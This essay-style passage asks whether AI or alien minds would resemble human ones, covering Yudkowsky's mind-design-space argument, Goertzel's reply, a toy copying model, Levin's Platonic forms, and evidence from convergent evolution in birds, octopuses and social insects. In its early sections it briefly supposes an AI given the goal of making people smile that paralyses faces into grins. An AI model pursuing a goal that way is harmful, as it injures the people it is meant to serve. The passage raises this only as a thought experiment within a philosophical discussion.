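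The number in step 2 has about 301 billion digits. It overcounts minds, since most strings of a trillion bits presumably specify nothing that thinks, but correcting it would hardly make it easier to generalise about minds. If only one string in 10<sup>100 billion</sup> specified a mind, there would still be about 10<sup>201 billion</sup> minds. A later version of the argument, in Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, uses only a billion yes-or-no design choices, which give at least 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> distinct designs. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

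Step 3 is where the argument needs more support. A large number of cases gives a claim many chances to fail only if it could fail in each of them. There are infinitely many even numbers, and not one of them threatens the claim that every even number is divisible by two. Suppose each of N minds independently has a probability ε of lacking property X. The probability that all of them have it is then

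(1 − ε)<sup>N</sup> ≈ e<sup>−εN</sup>

With N as large as Yudkowsky's, this probability is practically zero even if ε is one in 10<sup>100</sup>. But if ε is exactly zero, the probability is 1, however many minds there are. For example, ε is zero for the claim that no finite mind can finish writing out all the prime numbers, because there are infinitely many of them.

The argument therefore has much more force against a generalisation that rests only on familiarity than against one that someone can prove. Yudkowsky has the first kind in mind. He thinks people usually predict what a mind will do by putting themselves in its place. They may also think of their own reasons for not doing something and conclude that no mind would do it, as if a ghost inside the machine would read the program and reject it. He allows for logical limits, since he claims only that almost any *logically consistent*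 property belongs to some mind.

Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed that a giant insect with a wholly different evolutionary history would find human women attractive. Yudkowsky suggests that they never asked what the insect would want, because they saw sexiness as a property of the woman herself rather than a reaction men have to her.

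One can also protect a generalisation about minds by refusing to count the exceptions as minds. Yudkowsky says he has seen people do this, dismissing anything that doesn't think the way they do as too stupid to be a mind. The generalisation then still holds, but we can no longer use it to predict what an alien or a machine will do.

### From possible minds to actual ones

Even if the counting argument is sound, it concerns which minds are possible, not which ones will exist. Nearly every published novel makes sense, even though nearly every possible string of a million letters and spaces is gibberish, because novelists do not choose their letters at random. We therefore cannot use the proportion of gibberish among possible strings to predict what the next novel will be like.

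The claim that most possible minds are unlike humans implies that the next mind will probably be unlike humans only if every possible mind is equally likely to be next. Yudkowsky does not assume this in the essay. His stated moral is only that people should ask what follows from a particular mind's makeup, because some other mind in the space does things differently. Arbital explicitly allows for properties that most minds share, and adds that if such a property is unwelcome, designers may find it worth searching for an unusual design that lacks it.

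It's not clear what "most possible minds" means, because the proportions depend on the notation used to specify minds. Suppose a computer stops reading a program at its last instruction and ignores whatever follows. If the program is k bits long, a fraction 2<sup>−k</sup> of all trillion-bit strings begin with it, and all of them specify the same mind. A program ten bits shorter begins 1,024 times as many strings. In this notation, a random string is more likely to specify any given simple mind than any given complicated one, and in another notation the odds would be different. So the assumption that minds are drawn at random is incomplete without an account of how they are drawn, and at that point it would be more useful to describe the process that actually makes them.

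### Minds that people engineer and teach

In *Superintelligence*, a critical review of Bostrom's book of the same name, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) recalls that people at Yudkowsky's research institute liked to argue for the danger of AI by talking about a "random mind" plucked from mindspace, which would almost surely not care about humans. Goertzel agrees that human-like or human-friendly minds are probably a small fraction of those that are physically possible. But he replies that "an artificial mind engineered and taught by humans is not random", and neither are its descendants. It starts from the systems people build, learns from its dealings with people, and continues to be shaped by one particular region of the universe.

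Goertzel also thinks we can learn little from the orthogonality thesis about which goals very intelligent minds will actually have, because it only concerns what is possible in principle. He points out that classical thermodynamics allows your head to spontaneously reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, and nobody spends much time worrying about that. Some kinds of intelligence may also be very bad at pursuing some kinds of goal.

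Bostrom suggests predicting what a superintelligence will want from who builds it and what goals they mean to give it, if they are competent enough to succeed, so he does not treat superintelligences as random draws. He also thinks that a digital mind made by copying a human brain might inherit that person's motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. These are claims about how minds come into existence, which is what Goertzel asks for.

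The best reply to Goertzel is that a process can be far from random and still miss its target. An archer with a bent sight will put every arrow in the same small patch, well to the left of the bullseye. Anyone who knew about the sight could predict where her next arrow would land, but she will hit the bullseye less often than somebody who shoots wildly. Similarly, if engineers do not pick minds at random, we have a reason to expect engineered minds to cluster, but this does not show that the cluster is near the engineers' own minds.

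Human values may also be a small target for anyone designing an AI. Bostrom says it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values and dispositions. He adds that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for people who knew how to make it intelligent. In one of his examples of how this could go wrong, which Goertzel discusses, an AI whose goal is to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins.

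Goertzel thinks such examples mainly count against giving an AI an explicit goal to maximise. A different sort of system might learn complicated human values by spending time with people, much as children do. He concedes that it could still "learn the wrong lessons". He also expects advanced AIs' experiences to lead them in directions very different from anything people now foresee, which gives little reason to think they will stay close to humans.

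So Goertzel's objection means we cannot infer that AIs will probably be unlike humans just because mindspace is large. That outcome could still be probable, depending on how well we can engineer and teach AIs to be like us, which is a separate question. If the objection succeeds, it also applies to other civilisations, because a mind that aliens engineered and taught would not be a random draw from mindspace either.

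### A model with 1,024 minds

A small model shows how much depends on the process. Suppose the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether it sleeps or protects its young, describe any mind completely. Each mind is a string of ten bits, so there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible minds. One of them is the human reference. A mind counts as "human-like" if its first seven bits match the reference. The last three bits can take any values, so there are 2<sup>3</sup>, or 8, human-like minds.

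If a mind is drawn at random, the chance that it is human-like is 8 in 1,024, or about 0.8%. Suppose instead that somebody makes a mind by copying the reference, and each bit independently has a 5% chance of flipping. All seven important bits survive with probability 0.95<sup>7</sup>, so the copy is human-like about 70% of the time. Copying can still produce any of the 1,024 minds, including the exact opposite of the reference, which would appear about once in 10 trillion copies. Yudkowsky would be right that not all minds are human-like, but Goertzel would also be right that this fact is a poor guide to which minds copying will produce.

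The other two reasons for clustering also fit in the model. Suppose that a mind works only if its first three bits are all the same. That leaves 256 workable minds, including all 8 human-like ones, so a random draw from the workable minds is human-like 3.1% of the time. Or suppose that the first seven bits are perfectly bundled, so that a single accident, with a 5% chance, flips all of them together. Each bit is just as likely to flip as before, but a copy is human-like 95% of the time instead of 70%.

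The bent sight corresponds to a copier that gets nine bits right every time but always gets one of the important seven wrong.

| How the mind comes about | Chance of being human-like |
|---|---|
| Random draw from all 1,024 minds | 0.8% |
| Random draw from the 256 workable minds | 3.1% |
| Copy, with each bit flipping separately | 70% |
| Copy, with the first seven bits flipping together | 95% |
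| Copy, with one important bit always wrong | 0% |

The minds in the last row are all identical and differ from the reference by only one bit. Whether that is close enough depends on which bit is wrong. If that bit records whether the mind cares about people, its other similarities to humans would do little to reassure anyone dealing with it.

Seven is also a small number of bits to get right. If being human-like required 100 particular bits to match, and each still had a 5% chance of flipping, only about 0.6% of copies would qualify. To get back to 70%, the copier would have to cut the error rate to about 0.36% per bit. The small-target worry is that a process can get each feature right 95% of the time and still nearly always fail if enough features matter. A copy of a copy has even more chances to go wrong, which matters for minds that build their own successors.

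An alien civilisation would presumably copy an alien reference. If that reference matches the human one on the first seven bits, an alien copy is human-like 70% of the time, as before. If it differs on one of the seven, the copy is human-like only when that bit flips and the other six do not, with probability 0.05 × 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 3.7%. With two differences, the probability falls to about 0.2%, below the 0.8% for a random draw.

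All of these figures come from invented inputs. Nobody knows how many features a mind has, how many of them matter, or how often real design or training gets one wrong. But anyone who confidently claims to know what an alien superintelligence would be like is implicitly assuming something about those numbers, and it would help to state that assumption.

### Levin's space of forms

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, has proposed a much more radical reason why minds might come in kinds. His preprint *Ingressing Minds* (2025) hypothesizes an ordered, non-physical space that contains mathematical facts, such as those about triangles and prime numbers, and also "kinds of minds". On this view, brains and other bodies act as pointers into the space rather than creating minds. Particular patterns enter the physical world through them, which Levin calls *ingressing*. If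 he is right, a human, an alien and a machine could have similar minds because their bodies point to the same pattern, even if they share no ancestry and none was copied from another.

In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin argues that if you keep asking why something in physics or biology is so, you eventually arrive at mathematical truths, such as the value of e, that no change to the constants of physics would alter. Mathematicians discover these truths rather than choose them. He then suggests dropping the assumption that everything in the realm of these truths is static. Some patterns in it might be goals or ways of behaving, and the more complex ones would be kinds of minds.

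Levin's evidence comes from living things that evolution never selected as wholes. Closer to Truth's *Levin’s Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space*, a summary of his theory, describes two of them. Xenobots are small constructs made of frog cells, some of which can replicate, and Anthrobots assemble themselves from human windpipe cells. Both have coherent shapes and behaviour. Levin asks where these come from, since there was never a population of xenobots for natural selection to work on. But the cells have a long evolutionary history, and their ability to stick together and move may be left over from their roles in frogs and people.

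Critics doubt that a separate realm of ideal forms is needed to explain such things. *Constraint, Not Ingression* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, argues that the same forms recur because the same physical constraints do. Snowflakes have six sides because the angle between the bonds in a water molecule makes the molecules lock into hexagonal rings as they freeze. Sunflower seeds form spirals because each new seed starts where there is most room, which places it about 137.5 degrees around from the previous one.

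Levin could answer that the sunflower explanation relies on the mathematical fact that this angle is the best one for avoiding overlap, and that nothing physical makes this fact true. He may be right, but a mathematical fact can be part of an explanation without acting on the plant. Closer to Truth raises the same difficulty, since philosophers have traditionally held that abstract objects do not cause anything.

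Levin responds by defining causation more broadly. He counts A as a cause of B if A is the most insightful explanation of why B happened and not something else, and also if changing A would have changed B. He thinks his patterns pass both tests. The second test is strange for him to rely on, because his argument begins from the claim that nothing could change the value of e. One can change which pattern a body supposedly points to only by changing the body, and then the physical change is enough to explain the result.

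Whether the space of forms would itself be divided into kinds is also disputed. *A Dialogue with Michael Levin*, by footnotes2plato, interprets the proposal using the philosophy of Alfred North Whitehead, who held that pure possibilities form a continuum and that separate, definite things arise only when actual events select from it. If Whitehead is right, minds could draw on a realm of forms, but any clusters would still come from what happens in the physical world.

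Levin's research programme is to measure how far a system's form and abilities exceed the effort that evolution or engineers put into it, to classify the patterns in the space, and to find out which bodies go with which patterns. Surprising abilities would not by themselves confirm his theory, because they could equally mean that existing models of cells and computation are incomplete. A map of the space would be more useful evidence if it predicted what sort of mind a new kind of body would have before anyone built it. Without such a map, the proposal gives no reason to think that aliens would be near humans, because the space might contain one kind of mind for all intelligent social animals or a different kind for every species.

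## Whether evolution elsewhere would produce minds like those on Earth

Any aliens who build a superintelligence presumably evolved, or were made by beings who did. How much their minds differ from human minds therefore depends on how much of the human mind is a response to problems that evolving animals face anywhere, and how much results from accidents of Earth's history. Biologists call it *convergence* when separate lineages arrive at similar results because they face similar problems, and *contingency* when an outcome depends on accidents that could have gone otherwise. The balance between the two may differ between thinking and motives.

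### Minsky on scarce resources and simple ideas

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, thought humans and aliens would be able to converse if the aliens wanted to. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he gives two reasons why both would think in similar ways, though he calls his arguments "very weak".

Minsky's first argument, his *economics* principle, starts from the fact that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. The concept of a thing helps an animal keep track of what is around it, and the concept of a goal helps it divide up its time. Minsky expects any intelligent alien to break hard problems into easier ones, describe things by their parts, look for causes, remember similar problems, plan before filling in the details, and look after itself.

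He considers the objection that aliens might take in whole scenes without dividing them into objects. A scene with 50 features has 2<sup>50</sup>, or about a quadrillion, subsets of features. An animal that stored only whole scenes would never see the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. If it divided scenes into objects, it could apply what it learned about one leopard to another leopard under a different tree.

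The second reason is his *sparseness* principle, that when fairly simple processes produce two similar things, the two things tend to be identical. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow started to run through all possible Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols by following a short list of rules. They could not get far because the number of machines grows so quickly. In one standard version with two symbols, there are 64 machines with one internal state, 20,736 with two and nearly 17 million with three. Among the first few thousand they tried, some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one.

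There are few short lists of rules, so short lists can do only a few things. A machine that counts but skips the number four needs extra rules, and a search that starts with the simplest machines will find ordinary counting long before this variant. Minsky argues that evolution also tries relatively simple things first, and so would come across the same few ideas on any planet. Arithmetic is his main example, because it is hard to change only slightly. If 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would equal 0, and 4 plus 5 would equal 3. A herder using this system could not tell the loss of six goats from the loss of none.

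The experiment shows that counting is common among the simplest machines of one type. But evolution modifies existing animals rather than working through a list of machines from the shortest up, so an idea that would be complicated to build from nothing may be easy for an animal that already has most of the machinery for some other purpose. Minsky makes the related point that standing on two feet feels easy to people but takes very complex machinery, so we can't tell by introspection which of our ideas are simple.

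Not all humans develop arithmetic either. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers, although they can match one row of objects with another. But nobody could design a computer without exact numbers, so Minsky's argument is stronger for aliens who could build a superintelligence than for intelligent aliens in general.

Minsky limits his claim to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when a species is still concerned with survival, communication and control of its surroundings. Beings far beyond that stage might care about things humans can't understand. He also expects sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, because these have many workable variants. He would be surprised if aliens had a different arithmetic, but he gives no reason to expect them to share a more complicated invention such as the sonnet.

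### Replaying the tape of life

Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, reached a similar conclusion from animals. In *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003), he argues that separate lineages have evolved the same solutions so often that something like human intelligence was very likely to appear once life was well under way. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, each evolved an eye with a lens that focuses an image on a retina. He also thinks that life may rarely begin. The palaeontologist George McGhee likewise holds that life's diversity has limits, perhaps on other planets too. In *On the Limits of Diversity*, a review of McGhee's book, Klimentidis (2012) attributes convergence to many organisms with a common origin exploiting the same finite set of ecological niches.

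Stephen Jay Gould drew the opposite lesson from the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in the Canadian Rockies that Conway Morris had helped to describe. Many of its animals, which lived about half a billion years ago, look like nothing alive today. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to that time and replaying it. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, a 2026 review, quotes his doubt that even a million replays would produce "anything like *Homo sapiens*" again.

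Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton, in *Convergent minds*, mention three of the accidents Gould pointed to. *Pikaia*, a small swimming animal that Gould regarded as an ancestor of the vertebrates, might have died out. So might the lobe-finned fish whose descendants walked onto land. And if a meteor had not killed off the dinosaurs other than birds, mammals might never have taken over their niches. Accidents like these could have lasting effects because the first steps in an embryo's development determine all the later ones. Once many later steps depend on an early one, almost any change to the early step ruins the embryo, so the lineage is stuck with its basic body plan.

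Gould was mainly concerned with bodies, however, and a planet without mammals might still have clever animals. Rachell Powell, a philosopher at Boston University, accepts much of his argument about bodies but thinks minds could be an exception. Powell's *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), published under the name Russell Powell, considers whether complex minds might be common in the universe if complex bodies are.

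Powell does not count every repetition as evidence against Gould. In a project summary for the Templeton Foundation, she criticises his opponents for failing to distinguish convergence from *parallelism*, in which related lineages repeat an outcome because they inherited the same developmental machinery. Parallelism appears to be common. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, surveyed known genetic differences among animals, plants and yeasts, and found that similar traits have often evolved through independent mutations in the same genes. Aliens would not have those genes, so such repetitions are weak evidence about alien evolution.

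Powell also objects to treating an animal as a package of traits, which she called the "bundling fallacy" on Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape* (2026). *Star Trek* gives its aliens human bodies along with human intelligence, and she thinks the film *Arrival* does much the same with the body of a cephalopod, such as an octopus or squid. She would consider each trait separately and ask whether evolution tends to repeat it.

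Her robust outcomes include brains that combine the senses into one scene, in which the animal can locate objects and classify them as prey, predators or obstacles. She thinks such brains arose separately in arthropods (the group that includes insects), vertebrates and cephalopods, each time in animals with good eyes and active bodies. Bees can even learn the concept of sameness. In a 2001 experiment, honeybees flew past a sample at the entrance to a maze and got sugar if they then chose the matching option inside. Bees that had learned to match smells went on to match colours without further training.

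Powell classes *cumulative culture*, in which each generation keeps and improves on the inventions of the last, as accidental. She says that humans went without much of it for about 99% of their history, even though they already had the anatomy and probably language, and that one could list 30 or 40 separate adaptations it may have required. She concludes that complex minds may be common in the universe and technological civilisations very rare.

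Anyone who asks how often intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it evolved at least once, so the existence of humans shows only that it is possible. Bees and octopuses, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours, provide evidence that our own existence does not, as Powell points out, because people could have asked the question on a planet without them.

How much convergence Powell finds depends on how she describes the traits. The ability to see objects laid out in space has evolved several times, but only mammals have a cortex with six layers. She prefers to define traits by what they do, and argues that otherwise we would have to say that octopuses can't see because their eyes don't work exactly like ours. This is reasonable, but the more loosely we describe a trait, the more likely aliens are to have it, and the less we learn about them from knowing that they do.

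### Planning in ravens and apes

Corvids, the family that includes crows and ravens, provide some of the most striking comparisons with apes. In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose from suitable and unsuitable tools, and sent it to another room. The apes often took a suitable tool with them and brought it back an hour later, when they could use it. In a second experiment the delay was 14 hours.

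Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) ran a similar test with five ravens. The birds learned to open a box with a particular stone and to exchange a particular token for food. Later, with no box or trading partner in sight, they had to choose the useful item from a tray that also held distractors. They usually chose correctly, even when they had to wait up to 17 hours to use it. Wild ravens hide food for later, so critics had suspected that their apparent foresight was only a special instinct for storing food. That instinct would not explain these results, because wild ravens do not barter or regularly use tools.

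A simpler possibility, though, is that the ravens came to value the stone for its own sake because it had repeatedly led to food during training, much as a dog may get excited about its lead. In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), Johan Lind simulated both experiments with a model that learns only by association and does not imagine the future. The model reproduced the behaviour of both the apes and the ravens.

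If Lind is right, the resemblance between ravens and apes is weaker evidence of convergence, because many animals learn by association and ravens and apes may have inherited the ability from a common ancestor. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, report a similar dispute over whether New Caledonian crows represent their future needs when they choose tools. They doubt that more experiments of the same kind will settle such disputes, because a result consistent with planning does not rule out the alternatives.

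The evidence on toolmaking is also less clear than it first seemed. In 2002, a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube in nine out of ten trials. This looked like sudden insight. Researchers later found that wild crows of her species also bend twigs when making tools, so Betty may have been adapting a habit she already had.

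Barton and Barrett have a more basic objection to claims of convergent thinking. Such claims assume that an animal's thinking can be separated from how it senses and moves, so that a crow and an ape could run the same mental process in different bodies. But it is hard to say where seeing stops and thinking starts. A macaque's primary visual cortex is 51% the size of a human's, but its later visual areas are only 14% the size of a human's. In people, those later areas are also involved in attention, working memory and handling numbers. If thinking is this closely tied to the body, an alien with a very different body might think very differently too.

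Barton and Barrett's evidence shows that one brain region can do several jobs. It does not show that animals with different bodies cannot solve the same problem, since a raven can pick out the right tool with its beak and an ape can do so with its hand. But they are surely right that the choice of tests is lopsided. Scientists have called crows "feathered apes", which treats apes as the standard. If researchers test only for abilities that humans have, they will find where other animals resemble humans and overlook abilities that humans lack.

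### Octopuses

The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a simple nervous system. An octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, about as many as a dog has in its cerebral cortex, but around two-thirds of the octopus's neurons are in its arms. An arm can still make a normal reaching movement with its connection to the brain cut.

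Because of this arrangement, some biologists doubted that an octopus could steer a single arm by sight. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues (2011) tested this with a transparent maze. Each octopus had to push one arm up a tube, out of the water, and then down into whichever of three compartments carried a visual mark. It could not smell its way there, because part of the route was in air. The octopuses learned the task, so the central brain must be able to direct an arm using what the eyes see.

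Divers in Indonesia have watched octopuses carry coconut shell halves across the open sea floor and later hide inside them. The shells slow the animal down and are no use to it while it carries them, so it seems to be carrying a tool for future use, although a fairly rigid instinct could produce the same behaviour.

Octopuses have abilities similar to those of some vertebrates, but their nervous systems are organized very differently. Many are solitary, and most live only a year or two, so they have little chance to learn from their elders. They may be as intelligent as crows without being close to developing technology such as radio.

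### How birds and mammals build their forebrains

The lineages of birds and mammals split about 320 million years ago (Zaremba 2025, *Development and Evolution of pallial cell types and structures in amniotes*). Much of the thinking in both groups depends on the *pallium*, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the layered neocortex. Birds have no neocortex, but some of their pallial circuits do equivalent jobs. Two studies in *Science* in February 2025 examined whether birds and mammals inherited these similarities from a common ancestor or evolved them separately.

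Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared chicks, geckos and mice. They recorded when each group of neurons formed in the embryo, which genes were active in individual cells, and where in the brain those cells were, and they modelled development mathematically. They found that a circuit's neurons formed at different times and in different brain regions across the species. One would expect the times and places to correspond if the three animals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), team member Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, because in both cases the end products work alike but the embryos make them in radically different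 ways.

The other study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025), used cell atlases to compare cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most types of inhibitory neurons, which dampen other neurons' activity, with mammals and reptiles. The excitatory neurons, which increase activity, are similar around the hippocampus but have diverged elsewhere in the pallium. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the work on circuits, says in a statement from Achucarro, a neuroscience centre in Spain, that most excitatory neurons evolved "in new and different ways in each species".

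Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved similar circuits separately, but partly from the same inherited cells. Grillo's comparison also fits, because bats and birds evolved wings separately but both by modifying a forelimb inherited from a common ancestor. Neither study tested what the animals could do, and both used chickens, which are not among the birds whose abilities rival those of apes. The studies are evidence that evolution can produce a similar brain circuit twice, but only indirect evidence that it can produce similar thoughts.

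### What can be learned from one planet

All of these animals are related, which limits what we can conclude from them about aliens.

| Compared with an ape | Last common ancestor | Shared from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | About 320 million years ago | A backbone, a forebrain and many types of neuron |
| Octopus | More than 500 million years ago | Neurons, many of the chemicals they use to signal, and many genes |
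| Alien | None | The laws of physics and mathematics |

Even the camera eyes of octopuses and humans did not evolve wholly independently, since both depend on versions of a gene called *Pax6*, which also helps build the eyes of flies. Eyes may evolve on any planet with light and moving animals, but they may also have evolved so readily on Earth because animals inherited genes suited to making them.

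*Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* describes how the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro explains convergent brains and eyes by physical, physiological and historical constraints. The physical constraints would also apply to aliens, because a lens has to bend light on any planet, but the historical ones apply only to descendants of the same ancestors. It is hard to tell from Earth's animals alone how much each kind of constraint contributes to a given resemblance.

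It can also be hard to tell whether species resemble each other because they gained an ability. Cartmill (2017), in *Convergent?*, warns that when several species have a trait that looks primitive, they may have separately lost an ability that their ancestor had. The only way to check is to map the trait onto the whole family tree.

Technology is the hardest outcome to predict, because only one species on Earth has built a technological civilisation. Anyone asking how often such civilisations arise will find at least one on their own planet, whether they arise on one in ten planets with animals or one in ten billion. Insects and dinosaurs each had more than a hundred million years and, as far as anyone knows, never built one. This suggests that the step from animal life to technological civilisation is not easy, but we can't infer from it how hard that step is.

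If Powell is right that cumulative culture is rare, this affects which aliens could build a superintelligence as well as how many could. A lone inventor could hardly go from stone tools to computers in one lifetime, so the builders would need ways to store knowledge, pass it on, and handle materials precisely. They would probably be closer to humans in these abilities than the average intelligent alien is, though this would not make their goals closer to ours.

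### Injury, food and offspring

Natural selection clearly favors some motives. Within a population, animals that avoid injury, seek food and help their offspring survive will usually leave more descendants than those that don't. None of this depends on Earth's chemistry, which is why Bostrom finds such motives less surprising in an evolved alien than in an AI.

But selection acts on what animals do, and several kinds of feeling, or perhaps none, could produce the same behaviour. Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, uses the octopus to argue that intelligent aliens might have no emotions. He reports that an octopus waits quietly in its den when crabs are scarce, whereas a hungry mammal becomes agitated and goes looking for food. His claim that octopuses are insensitive to burns now looks doubtful. In experiments that Robyn Crook published in 2021, octopuses avoided a chamber where they had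 been injected with acid, and came to prefer one where they had then been given an anaesthetic. They appear to care about injury, even if they do not show it as a mammal would.

How much a parent cares for its young also depends on how the species reproduces. An octopus may lay 250,000 eggs and breed only once. If the population is stable, about two of the young survive to replace their parents, or one in 125,000. Following each hatchling would be hopeless, and the mother instead guards the whole clutch until it hatches, often starving to death. If a human couple in a stable population has four children, two would grow up to have families of their own, so effort spent on one child can make a large difference.

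Freitas lists four conditions that favour parental love: warm blood, few offspring, helpless young, and flexible intelligence that parents can train. The last two probably matter most for a civilisation, because its young have much to learn. But the teachers need not be the parents. A species whose young hatch by the thousand and then join any adults that accept them could educate its young very well without having any concept of parental love.

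Aliens might also have motives with no human counterpart. Freitas imagines an animal that senses humidity and air pressure precisely. When the weather turns, it digs furiously, smears itself with sap, defends its territory and mates. Astronauts might take this for rage or lust, but Freitas says the animal would be "feeling *badweather*". The emotion would still serve familiar purposes, such as taking shelter before a storm.

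### When cooperation pays

Selection can also favour helping others, even non-relatives, if the same individuals keep meeting. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton showed this in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). In a simplified version of their model, two animals can each help the other whenever they meet. Helping lowers the giver's fitness by c and raises the receiver's by b, which is larger than c. After each meeting, the two will meet again with probability w.

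Suppose one animal uses a rule called *tit for tat*: help at the first meeting, and after that do whatever the other did last time. If its partner uses the same rule, both help every time. They gain b − c per meeting, and they can expect 1/(1 − w) meetings in all. A partner who never helps gains b at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Returning favours therefore pays better than cheating when

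(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to wb > c.

Suppose an animal that shares a meal loses 2 units and its hungry neighbour gains 6. The condition then becomes that w must be greater than 1/3. If w is 0.9, the animals can expect ten meetings, and each gains 40 by cooperating, compared with 6 for a cheat. If w is only 0.2, they can expect 1.25 meetings, and each gains 5 by cooperating, so a cheat does better with 6.

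This calculation is not specific to humans, or even to animals, so it should apply on any planet where individuals meet repeatedly, recognise one another and remember what happened. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1971 that gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats evolved in humans to manage the exchange of favours. Aliens who live by such exchanges would need something to serve the same function.

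Cooperation is not guaranteed, however. If everyone else cheats, a lone animal that plays tit for tat gives away 2 units to each new partner and gets nothing back, so cheating is stable too. Cooperation can start only if cooperators meet each other often enough. Many other rules, some harsher or more forgiving than tit for tat, can also be stable once most of a population follows them. In *For fiction*, a discussion on the website LessWrong about how evolved alien minds might differ from human ones, one contributor suggests that aliens' emotions could encode a different strategy from ours, or different expectations about which games they will have to play.

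### Colonies and clones

Relatives can cooperate without exchanging favours. Under a rule that Hamilton published in 1964, selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is how many extra offspring the relative has as a result, and c is how many fewer the helper has. For full human siblings r is 1/2, so the relative must gain more than twice as many offspring as the helper loses. The rule helps explain the extreme cooperation of ants and bees, whose workers are mostly sisters and seldom reproduce.

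The biologist Edward O. Wilson imagined an insect-like civilisation. Freitas reproduces Wilson's list of its customs, which includes cannibalism, soldier castes, mutual regurgitation and obeisance to the queen, next to an anthropologist's list of customs found in human societies. Wilson wanted to show that human nature is only "one hodgepodge out of many conceivable", but 31 of the 54 customs on his list also appear on the human one, including education, law, medicine, trade, gift-giving and greetings. The overlap shows that even someone trying to imagine a very different society gave it many of the same institutions, but it is not evidence about aliens, because Wilson made up the list.

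Real insects provide some support for this. Powell argues that ant and bee colonies have social norms, meaning rules that ordinary members enforce on one another. Honeybee workers, for instance, eat eggs that other workers have laid. Powell argues that chimpanzees have hardly any such norms, because dominant chimpanzees mostly just impose their will on others. Powell defines norms by what they do, so the argument does not require bees to have an idea of right and wrong, which they presumably lack. Even someone who thinks a rule nobody understands is not a norm can agree that humans and bees face the same problem of stopping individuals from breeding or feeding at the group's expense.

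A colony could also be a single mind. In an essay on Centauri Dreams, the writer Michael Chorost describes his novel about intelligent colonies whose individual insects have no language and hardly any consciousness. In such a species, selection would favour care for the colony, and losing a hundred workers might matter to the colony about as much as a grazed knee matters to a child. Chorost struggled to think of a plot because he couldn't see why the colonies and humans would want anything from each other. He had ruled out war and trade because both require species similar enough to have something to fight over or exchange.

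If the members of an asexual group are all clones of one another, their relatedness (r) is 1, and selection favours any sacrifice that increases a relative's reproduction more than it reduces the individual's own. Some aphids reproduce by cloning and produce sterile soldiers that die defending their sisters. An intelligent species of this sort might find human selfishness baffling. It would have no need for courtship or sexual jealousy, and its members might not fear death as humans do so long as their sisters survived.

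Asexual reproduction would also affect how the species clusters in mindspace. Yudkowsky argued that humans have similar minds because they belong to one sexually reproducing species, whose members' genes must stay compatible. Clones don't have this constraint, so the members of each clonal family could be almost identical while the family drifted steadily away from the others. One planet might then hold many small clusters instead of one. It is unclear how often such a species would become intelligent, since most asexual animal lineages on Earth seem to die out fairly quickly.

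An evolved alien is likely to protect something, but what it protects depends on how it lives and reproduces. Humans mainly protect themselves, their families and their friends, while bees protect their hive and soldier aphids protect their genetically identical colony-mates.

### The Babyeaters

Darwin saw that the conditions in which a species evolves could affect its morality. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He thought such creatures would still have a conscience, but they would feel obliged to do different things.

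Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) takes this idea further. Its human characters meet the Babyeaters, an intelligent species whose ancestors had far more young than they could feed. Tribes that ate most of their children did well, but any parent who secretly spared its own would have gained at the others' expense, so the tribes punished parents who refused. By the time humans meet them, the Babyeaters have spaceships and no longer need to limit their numbers this way. They still eat their children, who can think and talk and do not want to die, and they regard doing so as the model of goodness.

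The Babyeaters pass every test of cooperation in the previous sections. They keep agreements, make sacrifices for the group and despise cheats. They see a parent who spares its child as humans see a tax evader, only much worse. Like humans, they are motivated to punish those who take more than their share, but they do not share human values about what is good and who deserves protection.

The story is fiction, so it cannot show how likely such aliens are. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion recalls that the Babyeaters' habit may have come from social pressure rather than evolution, while another objects to calling it merely social. Burying beetles on Earth do something similar. They raise their larvae on the carcass of a small animal, and if more hatch than the carcass can feed, the parents eat some of them. But beetles have no morality, so their behavior cannot show whether a species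 with this habit would come to admire it or look for a way to stop as it grew more intelligent.

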